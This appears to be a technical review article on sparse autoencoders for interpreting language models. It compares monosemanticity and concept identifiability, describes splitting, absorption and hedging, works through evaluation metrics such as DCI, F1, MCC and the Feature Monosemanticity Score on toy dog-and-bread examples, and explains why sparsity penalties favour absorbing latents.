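# Monosemanticity and concept identifiability as criteria for sparse autoencoder dictionaries

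## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what the two criteria ask of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each pattern of activity as a short list of active units from a very large set. The units are called latents, and the full set is called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a word that begins with S. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 SAE studies in language processing alone.

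Monosemanticity requires each latent in a dictionary to encode a single concept, so a latent that responds to several unrelated things violates it. Concept identifiability requires few latents, ideally one, to capture each concept, rather than many latents each capturing part of it. This second criterion has no settled name in the literature, and papers also call it completeness, compactness, non-redundancy or absence of splitting. In both definitions, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name or that generated the data. Many papers use "feature" for both concepts and latents, which hides the mismatch between them that the two criteria address.

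### Why single neurons are hard to read

Concepts can sometimes be found in individual neurons, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond cleanly to curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

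The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer's activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose that each concept has its own direction in that space, and that the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more if they can be slightly off perpendicular. Concepts then interfere with each other, so when one is present, others look faintly present too. This interference matters less when concepts are rare, because two concepts with overlapping directions seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can cut off the faint false signals. In one of the toy experiments, a network had to represent five concepts in two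 dimensions. When the concepts were almost always present, it represented only the two most important. When they were rarer, it represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular.

When concepts outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. But a polysemantic neuron does not by itself show that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular concept directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one context, the network predicts that context's word perfectly but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of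 (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. This kind of reasoning, along with failed experiments, persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build networks with monosemantic neurons and to decompose already trained networks instead.

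### The autoencoder and its loss

If an activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions, a second network can try to find the directions. This is an old mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate way of solving it. In the standard form, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) set out in *SynthSAEBench*, the SAE takes an activation $x$ with $D$ entries and computes

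$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$z$ is a list of $M$ numbers, one per latent, and $M$ is the width of the dictionary. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, and row $i$ holds the weights that latent $i$ applies to the activation. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each latent's result up or down, which in effect sets how well the activation must match those weights for the latent to fire. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so a latent fires only when its result is positive. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $M$ columns, and column $i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $z_i$. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed vector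 that the SAE subtracts from the activation before encoding and adds back after decoding.

A latent therefore has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction when it does. The equations do not require the two to match.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small, averaged over a great many activations (8 billion of them in *Towards Monosemanticity*):

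$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The function $\mathcal{S}$ penalizes activity and is traditionally the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in $z$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies this limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. The optional last term, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

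Two quantities describe the resulting dictionary, width and L0. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and the experimenter controls it through $\lambda$ or $k$. The two can vary separately, so a wider dictionary doesn't have to have more latents active on each input.

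Nobody knows the right width in advance, because the number of concepts in a trained model is unknown. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, work out the effects of choosing the wrong width. With too few latents, some concepts go missing or some latents have to cover several. With too many, some latents never fire or several of them duplicate one concept. Even the right width would not guarantee that the dictionary recovers the intended structure, because no term in the loss refers to concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of the intended structure has to be tested separately.

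### The two criteria side by side

To check monosemanticity, one starts with a latent and finds everything that activates it. Checking concept identifiability goes in the other direction, from a concept to the latents that represent it. Meeting one criterion does not show that a dictionary meets the other.

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs includes 100 that show a dog and another 100 that show a teapot. One dictionary has twenty latents for dogs, one per breed, and each fires on the five photographs of its breed and on nothing else. It has no latent for dogs in general, so even the best single latent finds only 5 of the 100 dogs. As a dog classifier, each breed latent has a precision of 100% (every firing is correct) and a recall of 5% (it finds 5% of the dogs). A second dictionary has a latent that fires on all 100 dogs and all 100 teapots. Its recall for dogs is 100%, but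 its precision is 50% because half of its firings are on teapots.

Both criteria are relative to a list of concepts. There is arguably nothing wrong with the breed latents, which work at a finer grain than "dog". If the list contains "poodle" and "beagle" but not "dog", the breed dictionary meets both criteria. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) likewise acknowledges that whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what one counts as a single thing, as opposed to a composition of related things.

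Composition is also why the criterion is "few latents, ideally one" rather than "one". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of birds with a yellow head, a yellow crown or a yellow throat. A dictionary might have one latent for yellow and others for the parts of the body, so that each attribute takes two latents and the yellow latent serves three attributes. Strict one-to-one matching would make the yellow latent look polysemantic, even though it is easy to interpret. Combining colour and body part is arguably a more sensible way to describe a bird than using a separate latent for each attribute.

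Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs recover the same dictionary, which is a different property from concept identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies when this holds and includes a proof that pairs each latent of one SAE with a counterpart in another. Statistical identifiability doesn't guarantee concept identifiability, because two runs could learn the same latents and both split "dog" into twenty breeds.

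### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Three failures recur throughout research on SAEs.

Splitting occurs when several latents divide one concept among them, often as the dictionary gets wider. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), reports one latent that fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words starting with a capital "L". They did not consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some users will prefer the finer distinction.

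Absorption is less benign. It occurs when a general latent does not fire on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. The same paper describes a latent that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short". That word has its own latent, whose decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction is correct without the general latent. The general latent's decoder direction still represents "starts with S", but its encoder now excludes "short".

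Hedging occurs in dictionaries that are too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use the term when a latent that should track one concept also includes part of a correlated concept for which the dictionary has no latent. This part can be negative if the two concepts tend not to occur together. Unlike absorption, hedging affects the encoder and decoder about equally.

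Splitting and absorption damage concept identifiability. Hedging damages monosemanticity, and so to some extent does absorption, since the "short" latent also carries part of a broader concept. Changing the dictionary's width doesn't easily solve these problems, because absorption gets worse as dictionaries widen and hedging gets worse as they narrow. These two effects come from different terms of the loss.

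### What each failure costs a user

Suppose an investigator wants to know why a model gave a certain answer and lists the latents that contributed most. One of them fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, an example from Zhang and Wang. The list may describe the computation accurately and still not show which of the two concepts mattered. Switching the latent off would not resolve the ambiguity, because it interferes with both.

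Scattering a concept across several latents makes it harder to detect. This matters for the use Chanin and colleagues have in mind, which is monitoring a model for bias or deceptive behaviour. A monitor built on one latent can be accurate on every example its builder inspects and still miss an arbitrary subset of the cases that matter. The information is still in the model, and another SAE latent may well capture it, so an inactive latent is poor evidence that its concept is absent.

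These problems also differ in how easy they are to detect. Someone who reads the inputs on which a latent fires has a fair chance of noticing that they are a mixture. But the inputs on which it should have fired and did not are missing from that set, so finding them requires knowing independently where the concept occurs.

### How the criteria entered the field

This difference probably helps explain why monosemanticity came first. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 established SAEs as a tool for language models, both building on earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the method as dictionary learning aimed at undoing superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* named its goal in the title. In it, Bricken and colleagues listed three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each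 latent fires, they can interpret its downstream effects, and the latents together account for much of what the layer does. None of these conditions requires a concept to be represented by only a few latents.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. In a random sample, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. The paper reports this gap but concentrates on specificity, which it treats as more important for ruling out polysemanticity. It also gives the first account of splitting in SAEs. Text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, had one latent in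 a dictionary of 512 and three in a dictionary of 4,096: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The paper interprets this as finer resolution and suggests that finding the correct number of latents might matter less than it seemed.

Concept identifiability came from other lines of work. In May 2023, Gurnee and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough to detect a given concept. They used k-sparse probes, classifiers that may use at most *k* neurons, to test more than 100 concepts in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The fewer neurons a concept needs, the more concentrated its representation is. The following year, Chanin and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to SAE latents and treated a jump in accuracy from each added latent as a sign that the concept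 was split across latents.

An older source is research on disentangled representations, where the goal is to learn codes with a separate variable for each factor that produced the data. Gurnee et al. and Bricken et al. both note the connection, though Bricken et al. add that an SAE faces a harder version of the task, with more latents than the activation has dimensions. The name "completeness" for concept identifiability comes from that literature, but Zhang and Wang use "completeness" to mean that every concept has at least one latent. They call the property of having only one latent per concept "non-redundancy", and derive both it and monosemanticity from the ideal of a one-to-one correspondence between latents and concepts. They argue that monosemanticity, the original goal, describes latents one at a time and so cannot specify what a whole dictionary should look like.

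## How the two criteria are defined and measured

Both criteria can be defined using a table with one row per latent and one column per concept. A latent is monosemantic if its row has only one large entry, and a concept is identifiable if its column has few large entries, ideally one. Existing measures differ in which quantity they use for the entries and in how they reduce a row or column to one number. These choices can change which of two dictionaries looks better.

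In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 100 show dogs (20 of them poodles), 100 show bread and 800 show neither. Dictionary A has a latent that fires on every dog image and every bread image. Dictionary B has one latent for the 80 dogs that are not poodles and another for the 20 poodles. No other latent in either dictionary responds to dogs, and A has no other latent for bread. The table below gives the number of images on which each latent fires.

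| Latent | Dog (100 images) | Bread (100 images) | Neither (800 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog or bread | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B: other dogs | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B: poodles | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A's latent has two large entries in its row, so it is polysemantic. Each of B's rows has only one large entry, but its dog column has two, so the dog concept is split between two latents.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. They point out that looking for the latents that match a concept and looking for the concepts that match a latent can give different matches. In their example, tigers activate latents 1, 2 and 4, but latent 4 also activates on cars, so it would be wrong to name latent 4 "tiger" just because tigers activate it.

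*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) combines the two criteria by defining monosemantic neurons as those in one-to-one correlation with their input features. An older measure, from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), uses only the row. It divides a neuron's strongest response to any single concept by the sum of its responses to all of them. If A's latent responds equally to dogs and bread, it scores 0.5, while a latent that responds to only one concept scores 1. The measure requires presenting concepts one at a time at a fixed strength, which is easy in a toy model but rarely possible in a language model.

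### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest way to grade a latent against a concept is to treat its firing as a yes-or-no prediction. Precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that it catches) then combine into one number, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are the example's values for the concept "dog". The last column is the Pearson correlation between firing and the presence of a dog.

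| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog or bread | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B: other dogs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| B: poodles | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B: either latent fires (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Low precision suggests a problem in the row and low recall suggests one in the column, but F1 doesn't show which of the two is low. A latent that fired on 50 of the dogs and nothing else would also get 0.67, but because of low recall, whereas A's problem is low precision.

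Precision also depends on what else is in the test set. Without the bread images, A's latent would have a precision of 1, and the problem would not be visible in the dog column. Precision depends on the threshold for "firing" as well. The Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* was far more precise when it was strongly active than when it was active at any level. Raising the threshold in such cases increases precision but lowers recall.

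The OR row shows that B has kept all the information about dogs but split it between two latents. Zhang and colleagues instead rank latents by F1 and combine them with AND, counting an input as detected only if all the selected latents fire. This would be useless for B's pair, since no image activates both, but it can help when latents are polysemantic. If one latent fires on dogs and bread and another on dogs and cars, only dogs activate both. An F1 for a group of latents therefore means little unless we know how they were combined.

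### Disentanglement and completeness

Research on disentangled representations offers a fuller scheme called DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. It scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Disentanglement corresponds to monosemanticity, and completeness to concept identifiability. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added two scores, explicitness and size.

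The procedure begins by training a probe, a simple classifier or regressor, to predict each concept from all the latents together. The cell $R_{ij}$ then holds the importance of latent $i$ to the probe for concept $j$. Importances cannot be negative, and each column adds up to 1. With $L$ latents and $K$ concepts, the disentanglement of latent $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{ik}}$$

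and the completeness of concept $j$ is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

The sums are negative entropies, where entropy measures how evenly the importance is spread. The score ranges from 1, when all the importance is in one cell (entropy 0), to 0, when every cell has an equal share (entropy 1). Rows need the extra normalisation because, unlike columns, they do not already add up to 1. Overall completeness is the unweighted average of $C_j$ over concepts. Overall disentanglement is an average of $D_i$ with weights $\rho_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_{ik}$, so latents that no probe uses do not count.

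The base of the logarithm keeps each score between 0 and 1, but it also makes the score depend on the size of the table. Suppose the probe for "dog" gives B's two latents importances of 0.8 and 0.2, matching the share of dogs each one detects. The entropy of this split is 0.72 bits. If the dictionary has only those two latents, the base is 2 and completeness is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If it has 16,384 latents, the entropy is divided by $\log_2 16{,}384 = 14$ and completeness is about 0.95, even though the two latents respond to dogs exactly as before. In the larger dictionary, a concept would have to be spread evenly over 128 latents for its completeness to fall to 0.5.

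Completeness scores are therefore hard to compare across dictionaries of different widths. This is a problem for a measure of splitting, because splitting tends to increase with width. The undivided entropy avoids this problem, since 0.72 bits is equivalent to about 1.65 equally weighted latents at either width.

Rows have the same weakness. The probes for "dog" and "bread" both depend entirely on A's mixed latent, so that latent's normalised row is one half and one half. If those are the only two concepts on the list, its disentanglement is 0. With 100 concepts it would be 0.85, although the latent has not changed. The ratio from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* would be 0.5 in both cases.

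The importances depend on the probe. A linear probe detects dogs by adding B's two latents together. If the latents are first rescaled to equal variance, as Eastwood and colleagues assume, their weights are about 0.66 and 0.34, and B's completeness drops from 0.28 to 0.07.

If B has no latent for bread, a probe for bread can still learn a little from the two dog latents, because an image of a dog is not an image of bread. Making each column add up to 1 also scales this weak evidence up to a full column, so the clean dog latents look partly related to bread.

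Informativeness, which is 1 minus the probe's prediction error, guards against this by showing whether the latents carry the concept at all. Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still predict well. Eastwood and colleagues plot the probe's loss against its capacity (the depth of a decision tree, for example) and take the area between this curve and the best loss achieved. Explicitness is 1 when the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 when the loss falls in a straight line from a baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows. Size is $K/L$, the number of concepts divided by the number of latents.

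The pattern of dictionary B also occurs in real SAEs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored several SAE designs on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high but completeness was low, so most latents tracked a single concept even though most concepts were spread over many latents.

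### k-sparse probes and correlation

A probe that can use every latent will detect a concept however it is spread across them, so a $k$-sparse probe is restricted to $k$ latents. The usual method first ranks the latents, either by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the concept, or by their weights in a classifier trained on all of them with a penalty on large weights. It then trains a new classifier on only the top $k$. Repeating this for increasing $k$ gives a curve of classifier performance, and the point where the curve levels off indicates how many latents the concept needs.

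For dogs, dictionary B's curve rises once, because one latent detects 80 of the dogs and two detect them all. Dictionary A's curve is flat and stays below a perfect score, because no other latent helps separate dogs from bread. Mueller and colleagues found that the curve began to level off at around 10 latents for most of their SAEs, but had not levelled off even at 50 for SAEs with the plain ReLU nonlinearity.

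A rising accuracy curve can also indicate a polysemantic latent rather than splitting. If dictionary A gained a clean latent for bread, a probe with $k = 2$ could detect dogs perfectly by giving the mixed latent a positive weight and the bread latent a negative one. Accuracy would then jump just as it does for B. The signs of the weights, or the inputs on which the second latent fires, would distinguish the two cases.

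The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between each concept and its best-matching latent, averaged over concepts. Mueller and colleagues choose the best latent for each concept separately, so A's mixed latent can be matched to both "dog" and "bread", and the MCC for the two is 0.67. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that matches latents to concepts one to one. In that version, the mixed latent can be matched to only one of the two concepts and the other is matched to an irrelevant latent. The MCC falls to about 0.33, so the one-to-one version penalises mixing more heavily. Neither version penalises splitting much, because B's best dog latent alone has a correlation of 0.88 with "dog".

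Choosing the best of thousands of latents also produces good matches by accident. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, a representation of pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when it had half as many entries as there were samples. An MCC for a wide dictionary is therefore hard to interpret without a large test set or a random baseline.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) proposed the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* because, they argued, existing methods measured how well one latent predicts a concept but not whether other latents also predict it. The score is computed from decision trees, which are classifiers that test one latent at a time.

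The first tree picks out the latent that best separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The accuracy of that latent alone is $\text{acc}_0$, the capacity. The next step removes the top $p$ latents, usually just one, and trains a new tree on the rest. If the concept was isolated in the latent that is now gone, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing:

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p = 2\,(\text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_p)$$

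The factor of 2 stretches the result to run from 0 to 1, since guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. A last step goes back to the first tree and records its accuracy at increasing depth, $\text{acc}^{\text{cum}}_i$. If one latent is enough, the deeper levels should add nothing:

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{acc}^{\text{cum}}_i - \text{acc}_0\right)$$

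The score for a concept is the capacity times the average of the local and global terms, and the overall FMS is the mean score over concepts. In the paper's example, a publicly available SAE for the language model Llama 3 had a capacity of 0.75, a local term of 0.10 and a global term of 0.79, for a score of 0.34.

Despite its name, FMS mostly measures concept identifiability. Both terms depend on whether other latents also carry the concept, which is a property of the concept's column. The latent's row affects the score only through the capacity, and only if the test set includes the other things the latent responds to.

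In the dog example, suppose the test uses the 100 dogs and 100 other images picked at random, about 11 of which will show bread. A's mixed latent is right about 94% of the time. Removing it reduces accuracy to chance, and deeper trees do no better than the latent alone, so its FMS is 0.89. In dictionary B, the better latent is right 90% of the time. After its removal, the poodle latent is still right 60% of the time, which gives a local term of 0.6. With depths counted as in the reference code for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, B's global term is 0.95 and its FMS is 0.70, so the polysemantic dictionary A scores higher. If all 100 of the other images showed bread, A's latent would do no better than guessing and its FMS would be 0.25.

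The published results fit this reading. On three sets of labelled text, covering toxicity, Shakespearean style and private information, a standard SAE averaged 0.70 for capacity, 0.02 for the local term and 0.76 for the global term, with an FMS of 0.27. The FMS is low largely because of the local term. Removing the best latent made almost no difference, because another was nearly as good. Härle and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs are not strictly monosemantic but spread concepts across latents. The results support the second claim well, but they do not show that individual latents respond to several things.

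### Are extra latents for a concept a defect?

FMS heavily penalizes duplicate latents. Two identical latents that each detected every dog perfectly would score only 0.5, because removing one would not make detection worse, even though either latent alone would have an F1 of 1.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, reject completeness as a requirement for interpretability. Their argument concerns classifiers that reason through a layer of named concepts, but it also applies to SAEs. A unit that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size confuses people, whereas several units that all follow hair colour, perhaps in slightly different ways, are each easy to understand. So they require each unit to follow one factor and to rise or fall steadily with it, but they allow several units to follow the same factor.

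This defence works well for duplicates but poorly for fragments. Marconato and colleagues' definition requires that fixing the factor also fixes the unit's value, whatever else varies. B's poodle latent fails this requirement for the factor "dog" because, when an image shows a dog, the latent can be on or off depending on the breed. Duplicates waste space and divide the credit when someone asks which latents mattered. Fragments also miss instances of the concept without any warning, which is the more serious problem for a monitor built on one latent. Completeness penalises both, while recall and one-latent probes penalise only fragments, so the choice of measure depends partly on which of the two matters to the user.

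### The one-to-one ideal

Zhang and Wang derive five criteria, including monosemanticity and concept identifiability, from a single goal, which is to have a set of units to which people can meaningfully attribute a model's behaviour. Four of the five describe how latents and concepts correspond, and two of those four are injectivity conditions. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

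- Non-redundancy: the map from latents to concepts is injective, so no two latents share a concept. Dictionary B fails, because both of its latents go to "dog".
- Completeness, in their sense of coverage: every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity: the map from concepts to latents is injective, so no two concepts share a latent. Dictionary A fails, because "dog" and "bread" go to the same one.
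- No dead units: every latent has a concept.
- Sparsity on each input: few latents are active at once.

A perfect one-to-one correspondence between latents and concepts does not guarantee sparsity. A thousand latents could still activate on one input, and an explanation with a thousand terms would be too long to be useful.

Each injectivity condition assumes the other. A map assigns each input exactly one output, so a map from latents to concepts assumes that each latent has one concept, and a map from concepts to latents assumes that each concept has one latent. Real dictionaries tend to violate both assumptions at once. The full table of latents and concepts describes them better because it allows any number of entries in a row or column.

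In these terms, a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must fail at either coverage or monosemanticity, and one with more must have either dead or redundant latents. In each case, training can influence which failure occurs but cannot prevent both. However, the argument assumes a definite number of concepts, and that number depends on the level of detail. For example, adding "poodle" to a list that already has "dog" raises the number by one without any change in the model.

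Monosemanticity is a property of a single latent and redundancy of a pair, so scoring a whole dictionary also requires a rule for averaging. Most evaluations weight all latents equally. Zhang and Wang object that latents are used very unequally. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They therefore group latents by their average share of the total activation and score each group separately. DCI uses the weights $\rho_i$, but these reflect how useful each latent is to a probe for the listed concepts, so a latent that dominates the reconstruction but matches none of those concepts would hardly count.

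Researchers can directly check monosemanticity in this sense only where they know the concepts and how those concepts relate to the latents, as in synthetic data or supervised settings. For an ordinary language model, no one has the full list of concepts, which are the columns. Some scores need no labels, such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026). These scores grade each latent by itself, so they can assess only rows.

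### Other meanings of identifiability

In statistics and representation learning, "identifiability" usually describes how closely a learned representation matches the factors that generated the data, up to some class of allowed changes. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. A representation that outputs $(2T, -R, 0.5I, 3V)$ identifies the factors up to reordering and rescaling, because each number is a multiple of one quantity. A representation in which every number is a different weighted sum of all four quantities identifies them only up to a linear map. It keeps all the information, but none of its numbers corresponds to a single quantity.

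Identifiability up to a linear map is much weaker than what SAE users want. For example, one latent might equal dog + bread and another dog + 2 × bread, where each word is 1 if the image contains that thing and 0 if not. Twice the first latent minus the second gives "dog", and the second minus the first gives "bread", so a linear probe would recover both concepts exactly. Yet both latents fire on every image that contains a dog or bread, so each is as polysemantic as the latent in dictionary A, and recovering either concept takes both latents.

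Eastwood and colleagues worked out which scores correspond to which kind of identifiability when there are as many latents as concepts. Under some conditions on the probe and its importances:

| Scores equal to 1 | The latents match the concepts up to |
|---|---|
| Informativeness, explicitness | an invertible linear map |
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness | reordering, and a separate invertible function for each latent |
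| All four | reordering and a change of sign |

High informativeness and explicitness, which SAEs often achieve, are therefore weak evidence that single latents can be interpreted. SAEs also have far more latents than any list has concepts, so the definition has to be loosened. Joshi and colleagues do this by asking whether some subset of the latents recovers the concepts and ignoring the rest. A dictionary with one perfect dog latent would pass this test even if it also had twenty latents for breeds.

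Statistical identifiability, the agreement between training runs, also comes in degrees. Mueller and colleagues adopt definitions in which it is strong if the latents of one model equal those of the other after reordering, rescaling and shifting, and weak if matching them takes a linear map plus a shift. Two models can meet even the strong definition when splitting occurs in both.

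## What theory says about the training objective

The training loss has no term for concepts, so training produces a dictionary that meets the two criteria only if such dictionaries also have a low loss. In a small example, one can check this by hand by comparing the losses of two dictionaries. When concepts tend to occur together, the dictionary with one latent per concept often has the higher loss. Several theorems guarantee that an SAE or a similar model recovers the true concepts, but their conditions mostly exclude the patterns of joint occurrence that cause this problem.

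### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents the concepts "dog" and "poodle" by perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1. Every poodle is a dog, so "poodle" occurs only with "dog". Suppose also that 15% of inputs show a dog of another breed, with activation $v_1$; 5% show a poodle, with activation $v_1 + v_2$; and 80% show no dog, with activation zero. Both dictionaries below reconstruct all three activations without error.

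| | Faithful pair | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 fires on | all dogs | dogs other than poodles |
| Latent 1 adds | $v_1$ | $v_1$ |
| Latent 2 fires on | poodles | poodles |
| Latent 2 adds | $v_2$ | $v_1 + v_2$ |
| Expected L0 | 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 | 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Precision of latent 1 for "dog" | 1 | 1 |
| Recall of latent 1 for "dog" | 1 | 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 |

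The absorbing pair needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction, so any L0 penalty favours it. Its general latent, latent 1, misses the poodles, which are a quarter of the dogs, but everything it fires on is a dog. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern if the encoder row of latent 1 is $v_1 - v_2$, since the latent's activation is then 0 on poodles and 1 on other dogs.

The other common ways of enforcing sparsity also favour the absorbing pair. Under an L1 penalty with decoder directions of length 1, latent 2 must fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$ to add $v_1 + v_2$. The expected penalty for the absorbing pair is then 0.15 + 0.05 × $\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the faithful pair. In a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, only one latent can fire on a poodle, so the faithful pair leaves an error and the absorbing pair doesn't.

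Chanin and colleagues, who first described absorption, proved that it lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy. They also trained a small SAE on four concepts with perpendicular directions. It learned one latent per concept when the concepts occurred independently. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only with another, the SAE learned an absorbing pair of latents for those two and still recovered the other two correctly.

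The hierarchy matters because the absorbing latent always adds both directions. If "poodle" also occurred without "dog" in a fraction $q$ of inputs, latent 2 would add $v_1$ to those reconstructions and cause a squared error of 1 in each. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the absorbing pair would then have the lower loss only if $0.05\lambda$ exceeded $q$. The fixed strengths also matter, because a latent that adds the two directions in a fixed ratio could not reconstruct every poodle input exactly if the strengths of the two concepts varied independently.

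### Hierarchies in general

Under an L1 penalty, a slightly absorbing pair of latents already beats a faithful one, which matters because training moves in small steps. Suppose the direction of latent 2 tilts from $v_2$ to $v_2 + 0.1v_1$. On a poodle, latent 1 then supplies only 0.9 of $v_1$, while latent 2 supplies a vector of length $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005. Total activity falls from 2 to 1.905 and the reconstruction does not change. The drop in latent 1's activity is proportional to the tilt, while the rise in latent 2's grows only with the tilt's square, so even a tiny tilt helps. There is always some activity to remove because latent 1 is active whenever latent 2 is.

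Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version: at an optimum, no latent fires only when another one does. His condition compares the cosine $c$ between two decoder directions with how one latent behaves while the other is off. Let $z_2$ be the activation of latent 2 and $\bar{z}_2$ its average. At an optimum, $-c$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

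$$u = \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2}$$

takes while latent 1 is off. Whenever latent 2 is off, $u$ equals −1. If latent 2 never fires without latent 1, then −1 is the only value available, so $c$ must be 1 and the two latents must point in the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "poodle", each firing wherever its concept occurs, therefore cannot be optimal, whatever the angle between their directions. Latents that fire independently and rarely pass the test easily, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off.

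Splitting and absorption both get around this condition by replacing a hierarchy with latents that never fire together. Splitting gives each dog breed its own latent. Absorption does nearly the same but keeps one latent for dogs without a breed latent, so Dorrell treats it as splitting with a leftover category.

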